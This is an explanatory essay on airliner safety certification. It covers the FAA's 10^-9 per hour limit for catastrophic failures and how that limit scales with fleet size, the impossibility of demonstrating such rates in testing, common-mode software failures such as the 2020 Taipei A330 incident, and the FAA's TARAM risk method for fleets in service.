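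The accompanying FAA rule kept the inverse relationship between a failure's severity and its allowed probability. It also tightened the requirements for hidden failures by adding limits on catastrophes that need only two failures, when one of them could go unnoticed for more than one flight. The four NTSB recommendations it lists as addressed were all made before the MAX crashes.

The analysis may still assume the crew succeeds if specialists judge the task manageable. In a complex situation, they may need to confirm their judgment in a simulator, but the circular's paragraphs on crew action do not require the test to reproduce every alert the failure would cause. Better data would help, but according to HSToday, the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA lacked quantifiable data on how pilots react to abnormal situations.

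## Checking the limit against the fleet's total flying hours

The derivation of the 10^-9 limit starts from an accident rate and never uses the number of airplanes. But "extremely improbable" means that the failure is not expected in the whole life of an airplane type, and whether a limit achieves this depends on how many airplanes there are and how much they fly. A limit of 10^-9 per hour easily satisfies the definition for a type that flies ten million hours in total, but allows one failure on average for a type that flies a billion.

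### The check from 1982

In a passage that Ladkin quotes from *Systematic safety* (1982), the British engineers Lloyd and Tye wrote that catastrophic system failures "should virtually never occur in the whole fleet life". They imagined a fleet of 100 airplanes, each flying 3,000 hours a year, with all of the hundred assumed catastrophic failure conditions exactly at the limit. The total rate is then 10^-7 per hour, and the fleet flies 300,000 hours a year, so it would have an average of 0.03 catastrophic system failures a year, or about one every 33 years. Lloyd and Tye thought this was close to "virtually never".

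Their check uses the first of these two formulas:

expected events = rate × hours

chance of at least one event = 1 − e^(−rate × hours)

The second formula follows from the chance that the event never happens. If the rate is 10^-9 per hour, the chance of getting through one hour without the event is 1 − 10^-9. The chance of getting through many hours is that number raised to the power of the number of hours, which is very nearly e^(−rate × hours), where e is about 2.718. This assumes that the rate stays constant and that an event in one hour does not make another more likely.

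When the expected number is small, the two formulas give almost the same answer. For example, 0.01 expected events mean about a 1 percent chance of at least one. The difference grows with the expected number. With one expected event, the chance of at least one is 63 percent, because some fleets would have two or more and others none.

Over 30 years, Lloyd and Tye's fleet flies 9 million hours and can expect 0.9 catastrophic system failures. The chance of at least one is 59 percent, so "virtually never" understates the risk. For any single failure condition, though, the expected number is 0.009 and the chance of at least one is 0.9 percent. The FAA's definition applies to each condition separately, and a fleet of this size meets it comfortably.

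### The same check for a large modern fleet

A fleet of 10,000 airplanes that each fly 3,000 hours a year accumulates 30 million hours a year, a hundred times as many as Lloyd and Tye assumed. In this fleet, a single failure condition at 10^-9 per flight hour carries the same risk as all hundred conditions in their example: 0.9 expected events in 30 years and a 59 percent chance of at least one. If a hundred conditions are at the limit, the fleet averages three catastrophic system failures a year.

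Some fleets are this large. Ladkin puts Boeing 737 deliveries at between 11,000 and 12,000 and says the Airbus A320 is similar. By early 2026, Airbus had delivered 12,497 airplanes of the A320 family, which includes the A318, A319 and A321. Surf Wiki, which copies Wikipedia's article, lists 11,481 in service. It is a weak source, but the number is plausible given the deliveries.

The A320 family's yearly flying hours have to be estimated. Boeing counted 30,660 jets in service worldwide in 2025 and 78.3 million flight hours, an average of about 2,550 hours per airplane. If the A320 family flies the average amount, it flies about 29 million hours a year. Airbus's own totals suggest a lower figure for earlier years, rising from more than 277 million hours in *A320 Facts and Figures* (2021) to more than 303 million in *A320 Family Facts and Figures* (2023), or about 18 million a year. But airlines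 were still recovering from the pandemic then, and Airbus has since delivered about 1,700 more airplanes. A condition at the limit would have a 59 percent chance of occurring in 30 years at 29 million hours a year, and a 42 percent chance at 18 million.

The table applies the formulas to fleets of different sizes. The Boeing 787 row uses Ladkin's count of 1,115 airplanes in service and Lloyd and Tye's 3,000 hours a year. The last row covers the world's large jets of all types, using their 2025 flying hours.

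| Airplanes | Hours per year | One condition at 10^-9: expected events in 30 years | Chance of at least one | A hundred conditions at 10^-9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lloyd and Tye's 100 | 0.3 million | 0.009 | 0.9% | One event in 33 years |
| Boeing 787, 1,115 | 3.3 million | 0.1 | 10% | One event in 3 years |
| Round figure, 10,000 | 30 million | 0.9 | 59% | 3 events a year |
| A320 family, 11,481 | 29 million | 0.88 | 59% | 2.9 events a year |
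| All large jets, 30,660 | 78 million | 2.3 | 90% | 7.8 events a year |

A successful aircraft type flies for more than thirty years. The A320 entered service in 1988, and Airbus had taken 19,635 orders for the family by early 2026. If each of those airplanes eventually flies 60,000 hours, the total will be about 1.2 billion hours. A condition at the limit would then occur 1.2 times on average, and the chance of at least one occurrence would be 69 percent.

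The FAA's description of the hazardous class has the same problem. A hazardous condition may occur "a few times" in the life of all airplanes of a type. At the limit of 10^-7, it would occur about 90 times in 30 years in a fleet of 10,000, about three times in a fleet of 330, and only about once in Lloyd and Tye's fleet. The description fits the limit for fleets of a few hundred airplanes, but some fleets have grown far larger and the limit has stayed the same.

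### Whether the limit has become too permissive

Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked mostly on cars, made this objection in August 2024 in the mailing-list message that Ladkin was answering. Koopman pointed out that a modern type may have many more airplanes, which fly more hours over more years and contain more equipment that can fail catastrophically. He thought that if the aim is never to have such a failure on any airplane of one type, the limit could easily be "a factor of 10-100 too permissive".

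The arithmetic supports his range. In a fleet that flies 900 million hours, a limit of 10^-10 would reduce the chance of at least one occurrence from 59 percent to about 9 percent. A limit of 10^-11 would reduce it to 0.9 percent, the same as for Lloyd and Tye's fleet. The FAA's tolerance of a factor of three would allow a rate of 3 × 10^-9, at which the fleet would have 2.7 expected occurrences and a 93 percent chance of at least one.

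Others in the discussion had estimated that 10^-9 implies one catastrophic accident every six to ten years. Derek Jones replied that this did not seem extremely improbable to him, and suggested that regulators might have chosen the figure when there were a tenth as many aircraft. But the estimate seems to have covered all the world's airliners, flying 10 to 15 hours a day. Boeing's 2025 figures give an average of seven hours a day, which makes the interval between accidents about 13 years. Koopman also noted that the FAA's definition covers the airplanes of one type, and most types fly far fewer hours than all the world's jets combined. But the interval is for one failure condition, and an airplane has many.

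Koopman supposed that the limit originally came from the number of airplanes of a popular type and the hours they flew. Ladkin, citing Lloyd and Tye, replied that it came from about three decades of experience after the Second World War. If the limit had come from a fleet size, regulators could recalculate it with a new fleet size. Because it came from an accident rate, a larger fleet does not change any step of the derivation, but it makes the result fit the definition less well.

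The FAA responds that airplanes designed this way remain acceptably safe in service. The accident record supports this, since systems and components have recently caused accidents at only about a thirteenth of 10^-7 per hour. The table therefore shows what the rules permit rather than what happens. But the FAA's response does not address Koopman's objection, which is about designs that only just meet the limit. A manufacturer could meet the numerical guidance for a very large fleet and still have a failure condition that is more likely than not to occur.

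The FAA's circular calls for "a sufficiently conservative showing" that the failure will not occur in the life of all airplanes of the type. An FAA engineer could read this as a reason to demand a probability below one in a billion for a type that will sell in the thousands, but the circular gives no method for adjusting the limit to the size of the fleet.

A fixed limit is practical because a manufacturer has to design the airplane before it knows how many it will sell, and a limit tied to sales would become stricter after the design was finished. A much lower limit might also achieve little. Koopman himself observed that once calculated probabilities are small enough, failures nobody anticipated are likely to be the main risk. Adding a backup to reduce a calculated probability from 10^-9 to 10^-11 would do nothing about those failures.

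The case for a fixed rate is strongest from the passenger's point of view. Someone who flies 100 hours a year on airplanes with a total catastrophic system failure rate of 10^-7 per hour has a risk of one in 100,000 each year, whether the fleet has 100 airplanes or 10,000. A larger fleet has more accidents because it carries more people. Under the definition of "extremely improbable", however, the event should not happen at all, and no fixed rate can guarantee that for every fleet size.

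### More accidents as traffic grows

The same multiplication applies to accidents from all causes. If the rate per hour stays the same and the hours double, the number of accidents doubles. Matthews (1992), writing for the Flight Safety Foundation, said that accidents per passenger-mile had been roughly constant in recent years and that traffic was expected to double in ten years. He warned that the number of accidents could double too unless the rate fell.

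Ashford (1991) was more optimistic about the trend. *Safety Challenges in the '90s* cited ICAO figures in which airliner hull losses fell from 45 per million departures in the late 1950s to 1.4 in 1990. A hull loss is an accident that destroys an airplane or damages it beyond repair. But at the 1990 rate, the 33.1 million departures Boeing counted in 2025 would have led to about 46 hull losses, or nearly one a week. People in the industry often warned in the 1990s that there would be about one major accident a week if the rate did not improve, and this calculation shows that the warning was reasonable.

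The rate did improve. In the United States, government and industry formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team in the late 1990s to reduce fatal accidents, and similar efforts followed elsewhere. Boeing found that departures were 22 percent higher in 2016–2025 than in the previous decade, while the fatal accident rate was 60 percent lower. The number of fatal accidents therefore fell by about half (1.22 × 0.40 = 0.49), which matches Boeing's count. Boeing recorded six hull losses in 2025, or seven with the Air India crash, which it left out. The comparison with 46 is not exact, because ICAO's 1990 figure may cover other kinds of airliners, but that could not explain most of the difference.

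The 10^-9 limit does not get stricter as traffic grows, so any further reduction in the rate must come from designs that do better than the limit or from changes in how airlines operate.

Boeing's *Global Commercial Fleet Will Top 50,000 Airplanes in 20 Years* (2026) forecasts that passenger traffic will double by 2045 and that the number of single-aisle jets, such as the 737 and A320, will nearly double to more than 36,000. If 50,000 jets each fly as many hours as today's average, they will accumulate about 128 million hours a year. At the recent rate of accidents from systems and components, about 8 × 10^-9 per hour, there would be about one such accident a year, compared with 0.6 at 2025 traffic. Keeping the number at 0.6 a year would require a rate almost 40 percent lower.

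### Hours or flights

The risk from a failure that matters only at certain points in a flight depends on the number of flights rather than the number of hours flown.

Suppose two aircraft types each fly 300 million hours in their lifetimes. The first makes two-hour flights and lands 150 million times, while the second makes ten-hour flights and lands 30 million times. Both have the same landing system, with a catastrophic fault that occurs on 5 landings in a billion.

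| | Short flights (2 hours) | Long flights (10 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime landings | 150 million | 30 million |
| Probability per landing | 5 × 10^-9 | 5 × 10^-9 |
| Divided by average flight length | 2.5 × 10^-9 per hour | 0.5 × 10^-9 per hour |
| Expected events in the life of the type | 0.75 | 0.15 |

Rates per landing and per hour both give the correct number of events, as long as the exposure is in the same unit. Both 5 × 10^-9 × 150 million landings and 2.5 × 10^-9 × 300 million hours equal 0.75. But the unit affects whether a design passes. When engineers divide the probability per landing by flight length, the long-haul type is well within the limit of 10^-9. The short-haul type is above it and can pass only because the FAA tolerates a factor of three.

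The FAA's 2024 circular treats such faults differently. If a failure condition matters only in certain phases of flight, manufacturers should divide its probability per flight by one hour, whatever the length of the flight, so that the risk is not "averaged out over a flight of mean duration". In the example, both types then have a probability of 5 × 10^-9 per hour, and both miss the limit.

MathPages' *Changes in Appendix F of AC 25.1309-1B* criticizes this rule, arguing that the division by flight length was never meant to turn a probability into a rate. According to MathPages' *Probability for Regulatory Requirements*, the purpose was to apply one limit to short-range and long-range airplanes by tying it to deaths per passenger-mile. Large airliners all cruise at roughly 500 miles per hour, so a ten-hour flight covers about 5,000 miles. A passenger who travels that far on two-hour flights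 lands five times instead of once, and has five times the risk from the landing fault. Dividing by flight length accounts for the extra landings, unlike dividing by one hour.

The FAA's version makes more sense for passengers who think in trips rather than miles. A landing fault is as likely after a two-hour flight as after a ten-hour one, and the FAA's rule sets the same limit for both. Boeing also reports its accident rates per departure. Voronoi's *Accident Rate by Aircraft Type* quotes Boeing's explanation that accidents correlate more strongly with departures than with flight hours.

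Accident rates per hour can also fall without flights becoming safer. Over the whole jet age, flights have averaged just under two hours, but in 2025 they averaged 2.4. If the risk of each flight had stayed the same, longer flights would have reduced the accident rate per hour by about 17 percent.

A hidden failure can leave an airplane one further failure away from a crash for many flights, until an inspection finds it. In an example from MathPages, a hidden failure arises seven times in the life of a fleet. If mechanics inspect for it every 10 flights, the fleet makes 70 flights with the failure present. If they inspect only every 10,000 flights, it makes 70,000, and the risk of a catastrophe is a thousand times greater, although the failure still occurs only seven times. The check therefore has to count the flights made with the failure present as well as the number of times it arises.

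The European guidance still divides by average flight length for every kind of failure, so the two authorities can reach different results for the same design. The FAA's rule is stricter for failures tied to one phase of flight whenever the average flight is longer than an hour, as it is for most airliners. MathPages recommends that manufacturers propose the European calculation to the FAA as an alternative.

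## Showing that a design meets a limit too small to test

Running a design and counting its failures is an impractical way to show that it meets a limit of one failure per billion flight hours, because the test would need more flying hours than all the world's jets have ever flown.

### Three billion hours without a failure

If a system fails at a constant rate, the chance that it runs for n hours without failing is e^(−rate × n). At a rate of 3/n per hour, that chance is e^−3, or about 5 percent, and at any higher rate it is smaller. Engineers who run the system for n hours and see no failures can therefore be 95 percent confident that the rate is below about 3/n.

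To bring 3/n down to 10^-9, n has to be three billion hours. Ten airplanes flying day and night would need about 34,000 years to fly that long. All the flying of the jet age adds up to just under two billion hours, which would be too few even if every airplane had been the same model. A single failure during the test would raise the required time to about 4.7 billion hours.

The limits for less severe failures are easier to test. Ten airplanes could confirm the limit for a major failure condition, 10^-5, in about three and a half years, but the hazardous limit of 10^-7 would take them about 340 years.

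Engineers can make failures in a mechanical part, such as a pump, appear sooner by running a thousand of them on benches at once, or by running them hotter and harder than any airplane would. Littlewood and Strigini explained in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) that software, by contrast, fails when a particular and unobvious combination of events occurs, so engineers usually have no stress they can increase to make it fail sooner.

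### What testing can establish about software

Littlewood and Strigini also asked what a person ought to believe after a test without failures. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the program, they worked out that

chance of running another t hours without failure = n ÷ (n + t)

where n is again the number of failure-free hours so far. A program that has run for 1,000 hours has an even chance of running for another 1,000, but only about a 0.1 percent chance of running for another million. An even chance of lasting a billion hours requires a billion hours of testing.

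Someone who already trusts the program, perhaps because the same team has written good ones before, can reach a stronger conclusion. Littlewood and Strigini calculated how much trust this takes. In their example, an observer wants to believe, after a 1,000-hour test, that the program has a 50 percent chance of lasting a million hours. One set of starting beliefs that allows this conclusion gives the program a 46 percent chance before the test, so nearly all of the observer's confidence comes from those beliefs.

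Fixing the faults found in testing doesn't solve the problem, because each improvement takes longer than the last. In data from a command and control system, the total testing time after 40 failures was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure. After 130 failures it was 70 times. Total testing time had grown almost twelvefold, while the estimated average time to the next failure had grown less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, and those that rarely cause failures remain. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of operation. Even that rate is about 2 × 10^-8 per hour, so one such fault with catastrophic effects would exceed the limit by a factor of 23. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and the only way to gain confidence in the repaired program is to run it again for a long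 time.

In the same year, two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, reached the same conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They found that standard statistical methods would require an impractical amount of testing, and that models of how programs improve as faults are removed could not reduce that amount enough.

Engineers can still demonstrate modest failure rates, though these results rule out very small ones. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) showed that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case. Ashmore thought this would not be practical in every case, so standards were unlikely to require it, and that manufacturers who merely followed a standard might miss chances to reduce risk. British guidance for nuclear plants, cited by Littlewood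 and Strigini, told assessors never to assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. By the 3/n rule, about 30,000 simulated emergencies without a failure would support that figure. Plant designers then have to add separate safety systems to cover the remaining risk.

### Multiplying small probabilities

Aircraft manufacturers estimate failure rates too low to test in much the same way. They measure the more frequent failures, then calculate how often dangerous combinations of them should occur. Their usual tool is a fault tree, a diagram with the failure condition at the top and its possible causes branching out below. Engineers multiply the probabilities of failures that must all happen to cause the condition, and add the probabilities of failures that could each cause it alone.

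Suppose a flight-control function has two identical channels, either of which can fly the airplane alone. Each channel fails once in 100,000 hours, a rate that a long bench test or an airline's repair records can establish. On a two-hour flight, each has a 2 × 10^-5 chance of failing. The chance that both fail on the same flight is 4 × 10^-10, or 2 × 10^-10 per hour, which is one-fifth of the limit. A third channel would reduce the chance of losing all channels to 4 × 10^-15 per hour. At that rate, one airplane would have to fly for about 28 billion years before anyone should expect all three to fail together.

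That last figure is not credible, because it assumes that the crew or the system notices every failure before the next flight and that no failure makes another more likely. Relaxing either assumption changes the result far more than any uncertainty about the rate of 10^-5 does.

Suppose first that one of the two channels is a backup that can fail unnoticed, and that mechanics check it every 1,000 hours. The chance that it is already dead rises from zero just after a check to 1 percent just before the next, and averages 0.5 percent. The working channel then fails while the backup is dead 5 × 10^-8 times per hour, fifty times the limit. In a case like this, the FAA accepts a chance of no more than 1 in 10,000 that the hidden failure is present, which here would mean a check every ten hours. It prefers that manufacturers design out hidden failures or have the system test itself, for instance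 when it powers up. A self-test before every flight would bring the rate in this example back to 2 × 10^-10 per hour.

Suppose instead that both channels report their failures, but that 1 percent of failures come from a cause that disables every channel at once, such as overheating or a bad batch of components. Such failures occur 10^-7 times per hour, a hundred times the limit, and adding more channels does not reduce that rate.

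| Assumption | Two channels, per hour | Three channels, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| All failures are independent and noticed | 2 × 10^-10 | 4 × 10^-15 |
| One backup fails silently, with a check every 1,000 hours | 5 × 10^-8 | 1 × 10^-12 |
| 1 in 100 failures disables every channel | 1 × 10^-7 | 1 × 10^-7 |
| 1 in 10,000 failures disables every channel | 1.2 × 10^-9 | 1 × 10^-9 |

To conclude that the design meets the limit, the manufacturer has to assume that no more than about one failure in 10,000 has a shared cause. By the 3/n rule, confirming this from service records would take about 30,000 failures of one channel, none of which also disabled the other. At one failure in 100,000 hours, collecting them would take three billion hours, as long as testing the whole system. Multiplying the channels' failure rates therefore still leaves the manufacturer needing evidence that nobody can collect,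 but now to support the assumption that the channels fail independently.

Engineers support the assumption by looking for shared causes. The FAA describes three kinds of search. In a zonal analysis, engineers go through the airplane compartment by compartment and work out what a failure in one piece of equipment could do to its neighbors. In a particular risk analysis, they start from an outside event, such as a bird strike, burst tire or fire, and trace everything it might damage. In a common mode analysis, they look for shared mistakes in design, manufacturing or maintenance. These searches find problems, and designers can then separate the wiring or use a different supplier. But the searches cannot produce the figure of 1 in 10,000, because they only cover causes that somebody thought of.

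### Why one failure may never be enough

If a fault tree were the only requirement, a manufacturer could depend on one extremely reliable part. A valve that failed once in ten billion hours, for example, would satisfy the limit without any backup. The ban on catastrophic single failures rules this out because it applies however unlikely the failure is.

The rule makes sense given what people can know. Claiming 10^-10 for one valve requires either thirty billion failure-free hours or a strong belief that the valve cannot break. For two channels, engineers can start from failure rates they have measured, and they can at least investigate whether the channels fail independently. The rule also protects against a wrong estimate. If the valve fails a thousand times as often as expected, a design that depends on it becomes a thousand times more dangerous, while one that survives its loss may be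 barely more dangerous.

The FAA also counts several failures as one unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. If both flight-control channels draw power from one generator, losing the generator counts as one failure, and the design is unacceptable even if the generator fails only once in ten billion hours. In the table above, a known cause of the shared failures would disqualify the design even in the last row, where the calculated rate is on the order of the limit.

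The rule usually applies even to a failure that matters only in bad weather. If the airplane's design allows it to land in fog, the analysis normally has to treat fog as certain. The few exceptions for physically implausible failures depend on the judgment of experienced people, and the FAA does not let manufacturers justify them with probabilities.

The rule works only if engineers notice that two failures are connected. The FAA gives the example of an intermittent short circuit in the wire that carries a signal to a monitor. The short can hide the fault that the monitor is meant to detect, and engineers who list only the most common ways for each part to fail would probably miss the short. They are even less likely to find an unknown mistake in the software.

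### Software without a failure rate

Two copies of a program are the clearest case of parts that fail together. Unlike identical pumps, which wear out at different times, they produce the same error at the same moment when given identical inputs.

The FAA leaves such mistakes out of the fault tree's numbers. Engineers can find them in a simple system by testing every state it can be in. A complex system has too many states to test, so the FAA instead accepts development assurance, the planned search for errors.

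For software, the process follows the DO-178 standard. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, describes DO-178B, the version then in force, which a revised edition soon replaced. DO-178B sorts software into five levels according to the worst failure condition it could cause, and sets objectives for each. Developers must write plans, requirements and designs, review and test them, and be able to trace each requirement to the corresponding code and tests. People independent of the development team must do some of the work.

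| Software level | Worst failure condition | Limit for that condition, per hour | Objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 10^-9 | 66 |
| B | Hazardous | 10^-7 | 65 |
| C | Major | 10^-5 | 57 |
| D | Minor | 10^-3 | 28 |

Each step up the table makes the limit a hundred times stricter, but the objectives only require more evidence that the program is correct, and Level A has just one more objective than Level B. Rushby points out that it isn't obvious why checking a program more thoroughly should make it fail a hundred times less often, or how much it does reduce the failure rate.

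Littlewood and Strigini's more basic objection was that if the 10^-9 requirement came from an analysis of accident risk, it would have to cover every kind of failure, including those caused by design. The derivation did start from accidents, and the tenth of them that regulators attributed to systems included accidents that began with a designer's mistake. Aviation therefore counts software errors in its target accident rate, but not in the calculation meant to show whether a design meets that target.

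Rushby's answer to the puzzle draws on work by Littlewood, Strigini and others. He suggests that careful development raises the chance that a program is perfect, meaning that it will never cause a safety failure however long it runs, rather than giving it some low failure rate. If engineers are right to be 99 percent sure that a program is perfect, the chance that it ever causes a catastrophe is at most 1 percent, whether the fleet flies ten million hours or a billion. Lloyd and Tye's fleet of 100 airplanes also had about a 1 percent chance of suffering any given failure condition at the 10^-9 limit.

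The 99 percent is hard to justify. Littlewood and Strigini considered a development method that has succeeded every time so far. For an observer with no other information, the chance that it succeeds again after n successes is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2), so 99 percent requires 98 successes in a row. Success means that the software never fails dangerously, which nobody knows until the airplanes retire. The formula also assumes that the next program resembles the previous ones, and Littlewood and Strigini found no accepted way to measure the resemblance. They asked, for example, whether building an automatic landing system is similar to building computerized flight controls.

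Perfection also depends on getting the requirements right. Rushby notes that most software errors come from wrong requirements. A program built to wrong requirements can pass every check against them and still be dangerous, as MCAS was on the 737 MAX.

### Three computers at Taipei

On 14 June 2020, a China Airlines Airbus A330 from Shanghai landed at Songshan Airport in Taipei. As it touched down, all three of its primary flight control computers shut down at almost the same time. Aviation Safety Network reports that the spoilers, the automatic brakes and both thrust reversers failed. The pilots braked by hand and stopped about 30 feet before the end of the runway, and none of the 87 people on board was hurt.

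No part had to break for this to happen. Each computer has a command channel and a monitoring channel, and shuts down if the two disagree by too much. This safeguard is meant to take a single faulty computer out of service. According to the investigators' findings, quoted in AeroInside's *China Airlines A333 at Taipei on Jun 14th 2020*, the computers were switching to the steering rules for the ground while a pilot was using the rudder pedals. In all three computers, the two channels were so far out of step that their rudder orders differed by more than the permitted amount, so all three shut down. Daniels (2021), in *A real-world Byzantine failure*, a message to the system safety mailing list, gave the cause as pairs of channels that were not synchronized closely enough.

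Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp (2023), in *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure*, count the event as a failure of shared software. They report that the software had supported more than 8.7 million flights with no other case of this kind. One event in 8.7 million flights is a rate of about 10^-7 per flight, although a single event is consistent with rates from about 3 × 10^-9 to 6 × 10^-7. If the three computers had failed independently, each would have had to fail about once every 200 landings to produce a triple failure that often, and airlines would have noticed that long before 2020.

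Under the FAA's rule for failures tied to one phase of flight, the observed rate is about 10^-7 per hour, roughly the limit for a hazardous condition and a hundred times the limit for a catastrophic one. With 30 feet of runway left, it is hard to be sure which class applies.

A similar failure happened before Taipei. Ashmore and colleagues describe the loss of the European rocket Ariane 5, which carried two inertial reference systems with identical hardware and software. The active system shut itself down when a number grew too large for the program to handle. The backup had shut down moments earlier for the same reason.

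Having separate teams write different programs for the same job makes the programs less likely to fail together, but by much less than multiplying their failure rates would suggest. In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested 27 programs that students had written from one set of requirements. The programs failed on the same inputs more often than independent programs would have. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so an input that defeats one programmer is more likely to defeat the next. Butler and Finelli concluded that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates that airliners need. In a related paper, *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, they added that the informal arguments for independence were too weak to let engineers take it for granted.

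Manufacturers have found the same thing in practice. When Boeing was developing a forerunner of the 777's flight controls, its separate teams had to ask so many questions about the requirements that they were no longer independent. For the 777, it relied mainly on different processors and compilers. Airbus used two types of computer and four different programs on the A320, but treated the differences as an extra precaution and did not relax its checks on any of the programs. The precaution helped on one early A320 flight, when the air conditioning failed and a batch of substandard components overheated, disabling both computers of one type. The computers of the other type took over. Even so, Ashmore and colleagues conclude that there is no preferred way to protect against shared software failures and no accepted way to measure how well a protection works.

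### Stable designs and long service

The remaining question is why airliners are so reliable if nobody can demonstrate it in advance. John Downer, who studies how engineers and regulators come to trust technology, calls this a paradox in *Rational Accidents* (2023). He argues that every test differs in some way from real operation and every model rests on assumptions, so even the most rigorous assessment may leave errors that nobody can detect. By this argument, no one should be able to reach, let alone certify, the reliability that regulators ask of an airliner, yet the accident record shows that airliners come close to it.

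Downer concludes that airliners' reliability must come from long service, not from the calculations. Airliner designs change slowly, and each one inherits most of its features from airplanes that have already flown for decades. That service has exposed mistakes that the assessments missed, often through accidents, and engineers have corrected them. On this account, the calculations mislead people about where the confidence comes from and encourage them to expect the same reliability from other technologies, such as nuclear reactors, that have the calculations but not the long service record.

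Other researchers agree with much of this. Littlewood and Strigini wrote that even if designers achieved such reliability, they would not know it until the product had been in use for a very long time, and they recommended small changes to trusted designs. Rushby attributes the good record of aircraft software partly to the similarity of airliners, the gap of 10 or 20 years between generations, and the industry's habit of investigating every accident. The 3/n rule also partly supports Downer. Regulators could use 30 million hours of flying, which the A320 family accumulates in about a year, to check the original target of 10^-7 per hour for all systems together.

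Even long service experience may not confirm the limit. If a failure condition had never occurred in the A320 family's first 300 million hours, its rate would probably be below 10^-8 per hour, but that bound is ten times the limit. Millions of flights had not revealed the problem that appeared at Taipei. A good record also doesn't always carry over when the design changes. Littlewood and Strigini warn that strengthening one part can shift the load to another that was not built for it, and that in some large programs, repairs eventually become as likely to make things worse as better.

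Defenders of the method can reply that regulators do not make the claim Downer attacks. The FAA does not accept the number on its own, and writes that an analysis is only as accurate as its assumptions. Engineers use fault trees largely to compare designs. In the two-channel example, the figure of 2 × 10^-10 deserves little trust, but the tree correctly shows that a backup that can fail silently makes the design hundreds of times worse, and that a third channel would not cure a shared cause. A designer with only the service record of older airplanes would not learn this until after an accident.

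The single-failure rule makes the reply stronger still. *Planning for super safety* calls fail-safe design the most important discipline in aviation safety and holds that today's safety levels would be impossible without it. A design that survives the loss of any one part survives it whatever the cause, including causes that no test or model anticipated. This answers Downer's point about undetectable errors, as long as the error affects one part at a time. It also helps to explain how airliners could change as much as they did. The A320 was the first airliner with digital electrical flight controls, so there was no record of similar airliners to rely on. More than twenty years after it entered service, Rushby wrote that nobody had ascribed a crash in passenger service to a software error, whereas such a change should have caused a series of software accidents if stability were the whole explanation.

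That record does not show that the A320's software would fail less than once in a billion hours. Airbus had also kept a mechanical backup for pitch and yaw, although it did not rely on the backup to meet its safety objectives. The reply therefore justifies the method as a way of designing airplanes, but it does not answer Downer's objection to the number as a prediction. A shared error can still make all the channels fail at once, and the manufacturer's estimate of how rarely that happens is a judgment. That judgment is least secure when a new type enters service, because the fleet has not yet flown enough hours to show whether the estimate is wrong.

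## Recalculating the risk once the fleet is flying

Once an airplane type is in service, its fleet produces data that the manufacturer did not have at certification. When airlines report a fault or an airplane crashes, the FAA can count the cases, divide by the hours flown and forecast how many people the fault would kill if nobody corrected it. It has done this since November 2011 with the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology, or TARAM. Before that, engineers relied on judgment and, to a lesser extent, on values loosely derived from the certification guidance, according to the FAA's draft policy statement *Risk Assessment Methodology for Transport Category Airplanes*.

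An FAA engineer does the calculation, and a Corrective Action Review Board decides whether to issue an airworthiness directive, an order that airlines must follow. If the danger looks urgent, the FAA can issue the directive before doing the calculation.

### From a fault to a number of deaths

TARAM produces two main results, the risk to the whole fleet and the risk to one person on board:

fleet risk = frequency × hours per day × airplanes × days × chance of an accident × share killed × people on board

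individual risk per flight hour = frequency × chance of an accident × share killed

The first four terms of the fleet formula give the expected number of faults by multiplying rate by hours, as in the earlier fleet check. The rest convert faults into deaths. A draft revision of the FAA's *Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) Handbook* illustrates the terms with a fictional airliner whose entertainment system has a capacitor that can short-circuit and start a fire.

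| Input | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Faults per flight hour | 9 in 8.64 million hours, or 1.04 × 10^-6 |
| Hours per day | Average use of each airplane | 2.1 |
| Airplanes | Average number in service over the period | 335 |
| Days | Time until the airplanes retire or get the correction | 12,053 (33 years) |
| Chance of an accident | Probability that one fault leads to a crash | 0.005 |
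| Share killed | Deaths per person on board, from past accidents | 0.68 |
| People on board | Seats plus crew | 78 |

The fleet is expected to fly about 8.5 million more hours and have 8.8 more short circuits, leading to 0.044 crashes and 2.3 deaths. For smaller airplanes such as this one, the FAA leaves out the number of people on board and counts "weighted events", in which a crash that kills everyone counts as one and a crash that kills half counts as a half. The fleet's expected total is 0.03 weighted events. The individual risk is 3.5 × 10^-9 per flight hour.

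The frequency comes from service records, but the chance of an accident is mostly judgment. One short circuit in nine burned through its metal case. The engineer assumed that one burn-through in 20 would start an uncontrollable fire and that nine in ten such fires would bring the airplane down. The worksheet for the same example gives one burn-through in four instead of one in 20. That would make the risk five times higher, and nothing in the service record could show which figure is right.

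If a fault has never occurred, the FAA suggests a frequency of 0.693 divided by the fleet's total hours. At that rate, the fleet would have had an even chance of flying those hours without a case. The 3/n rule for testing gives a figure more than four times higher because it sets an upper bound. TARAM is supposed to use best estimates, and the draft tells engineers not to inflate them to allow for uncertainty, since exaggerated risks could draw limited resources away from real ones.

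### The guideline values

The FAA compares the results with a set of guideline values. The 2011 values appear in *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022), a review by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science.

| Measure | 2011 handbook | Draft revision |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet risk over the remaining life, without correction | 0.02 weighted events for passenger fleets | 3 deaths, or 0.02 weighted events for airplanes carrying fewer than 150 people |
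| Individual risk, without correction | 10^-7 per hour | 10^-7 per hour |
| Fleet risk while the correction is under way | 3 deaths | 3 deaths or 0.02 weighted events; 1 death or 0.0067 weighted events if the aim is to prevent a second catastrophic airline accident |
| Individual risk that may call for urgent action | 10^-6 per hour | 10^-6 per hour |
| Individual risk at which airliners should not carry passengers at all | 10^-5 per hour | 10^-5 per hour |

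A result above one of the first two values suggests that a fault needs a mandatory correction. But the FAA writes that its guidelines do not "limit or compel safety action". The board can weigh other factors, although risk is supposed to come first.

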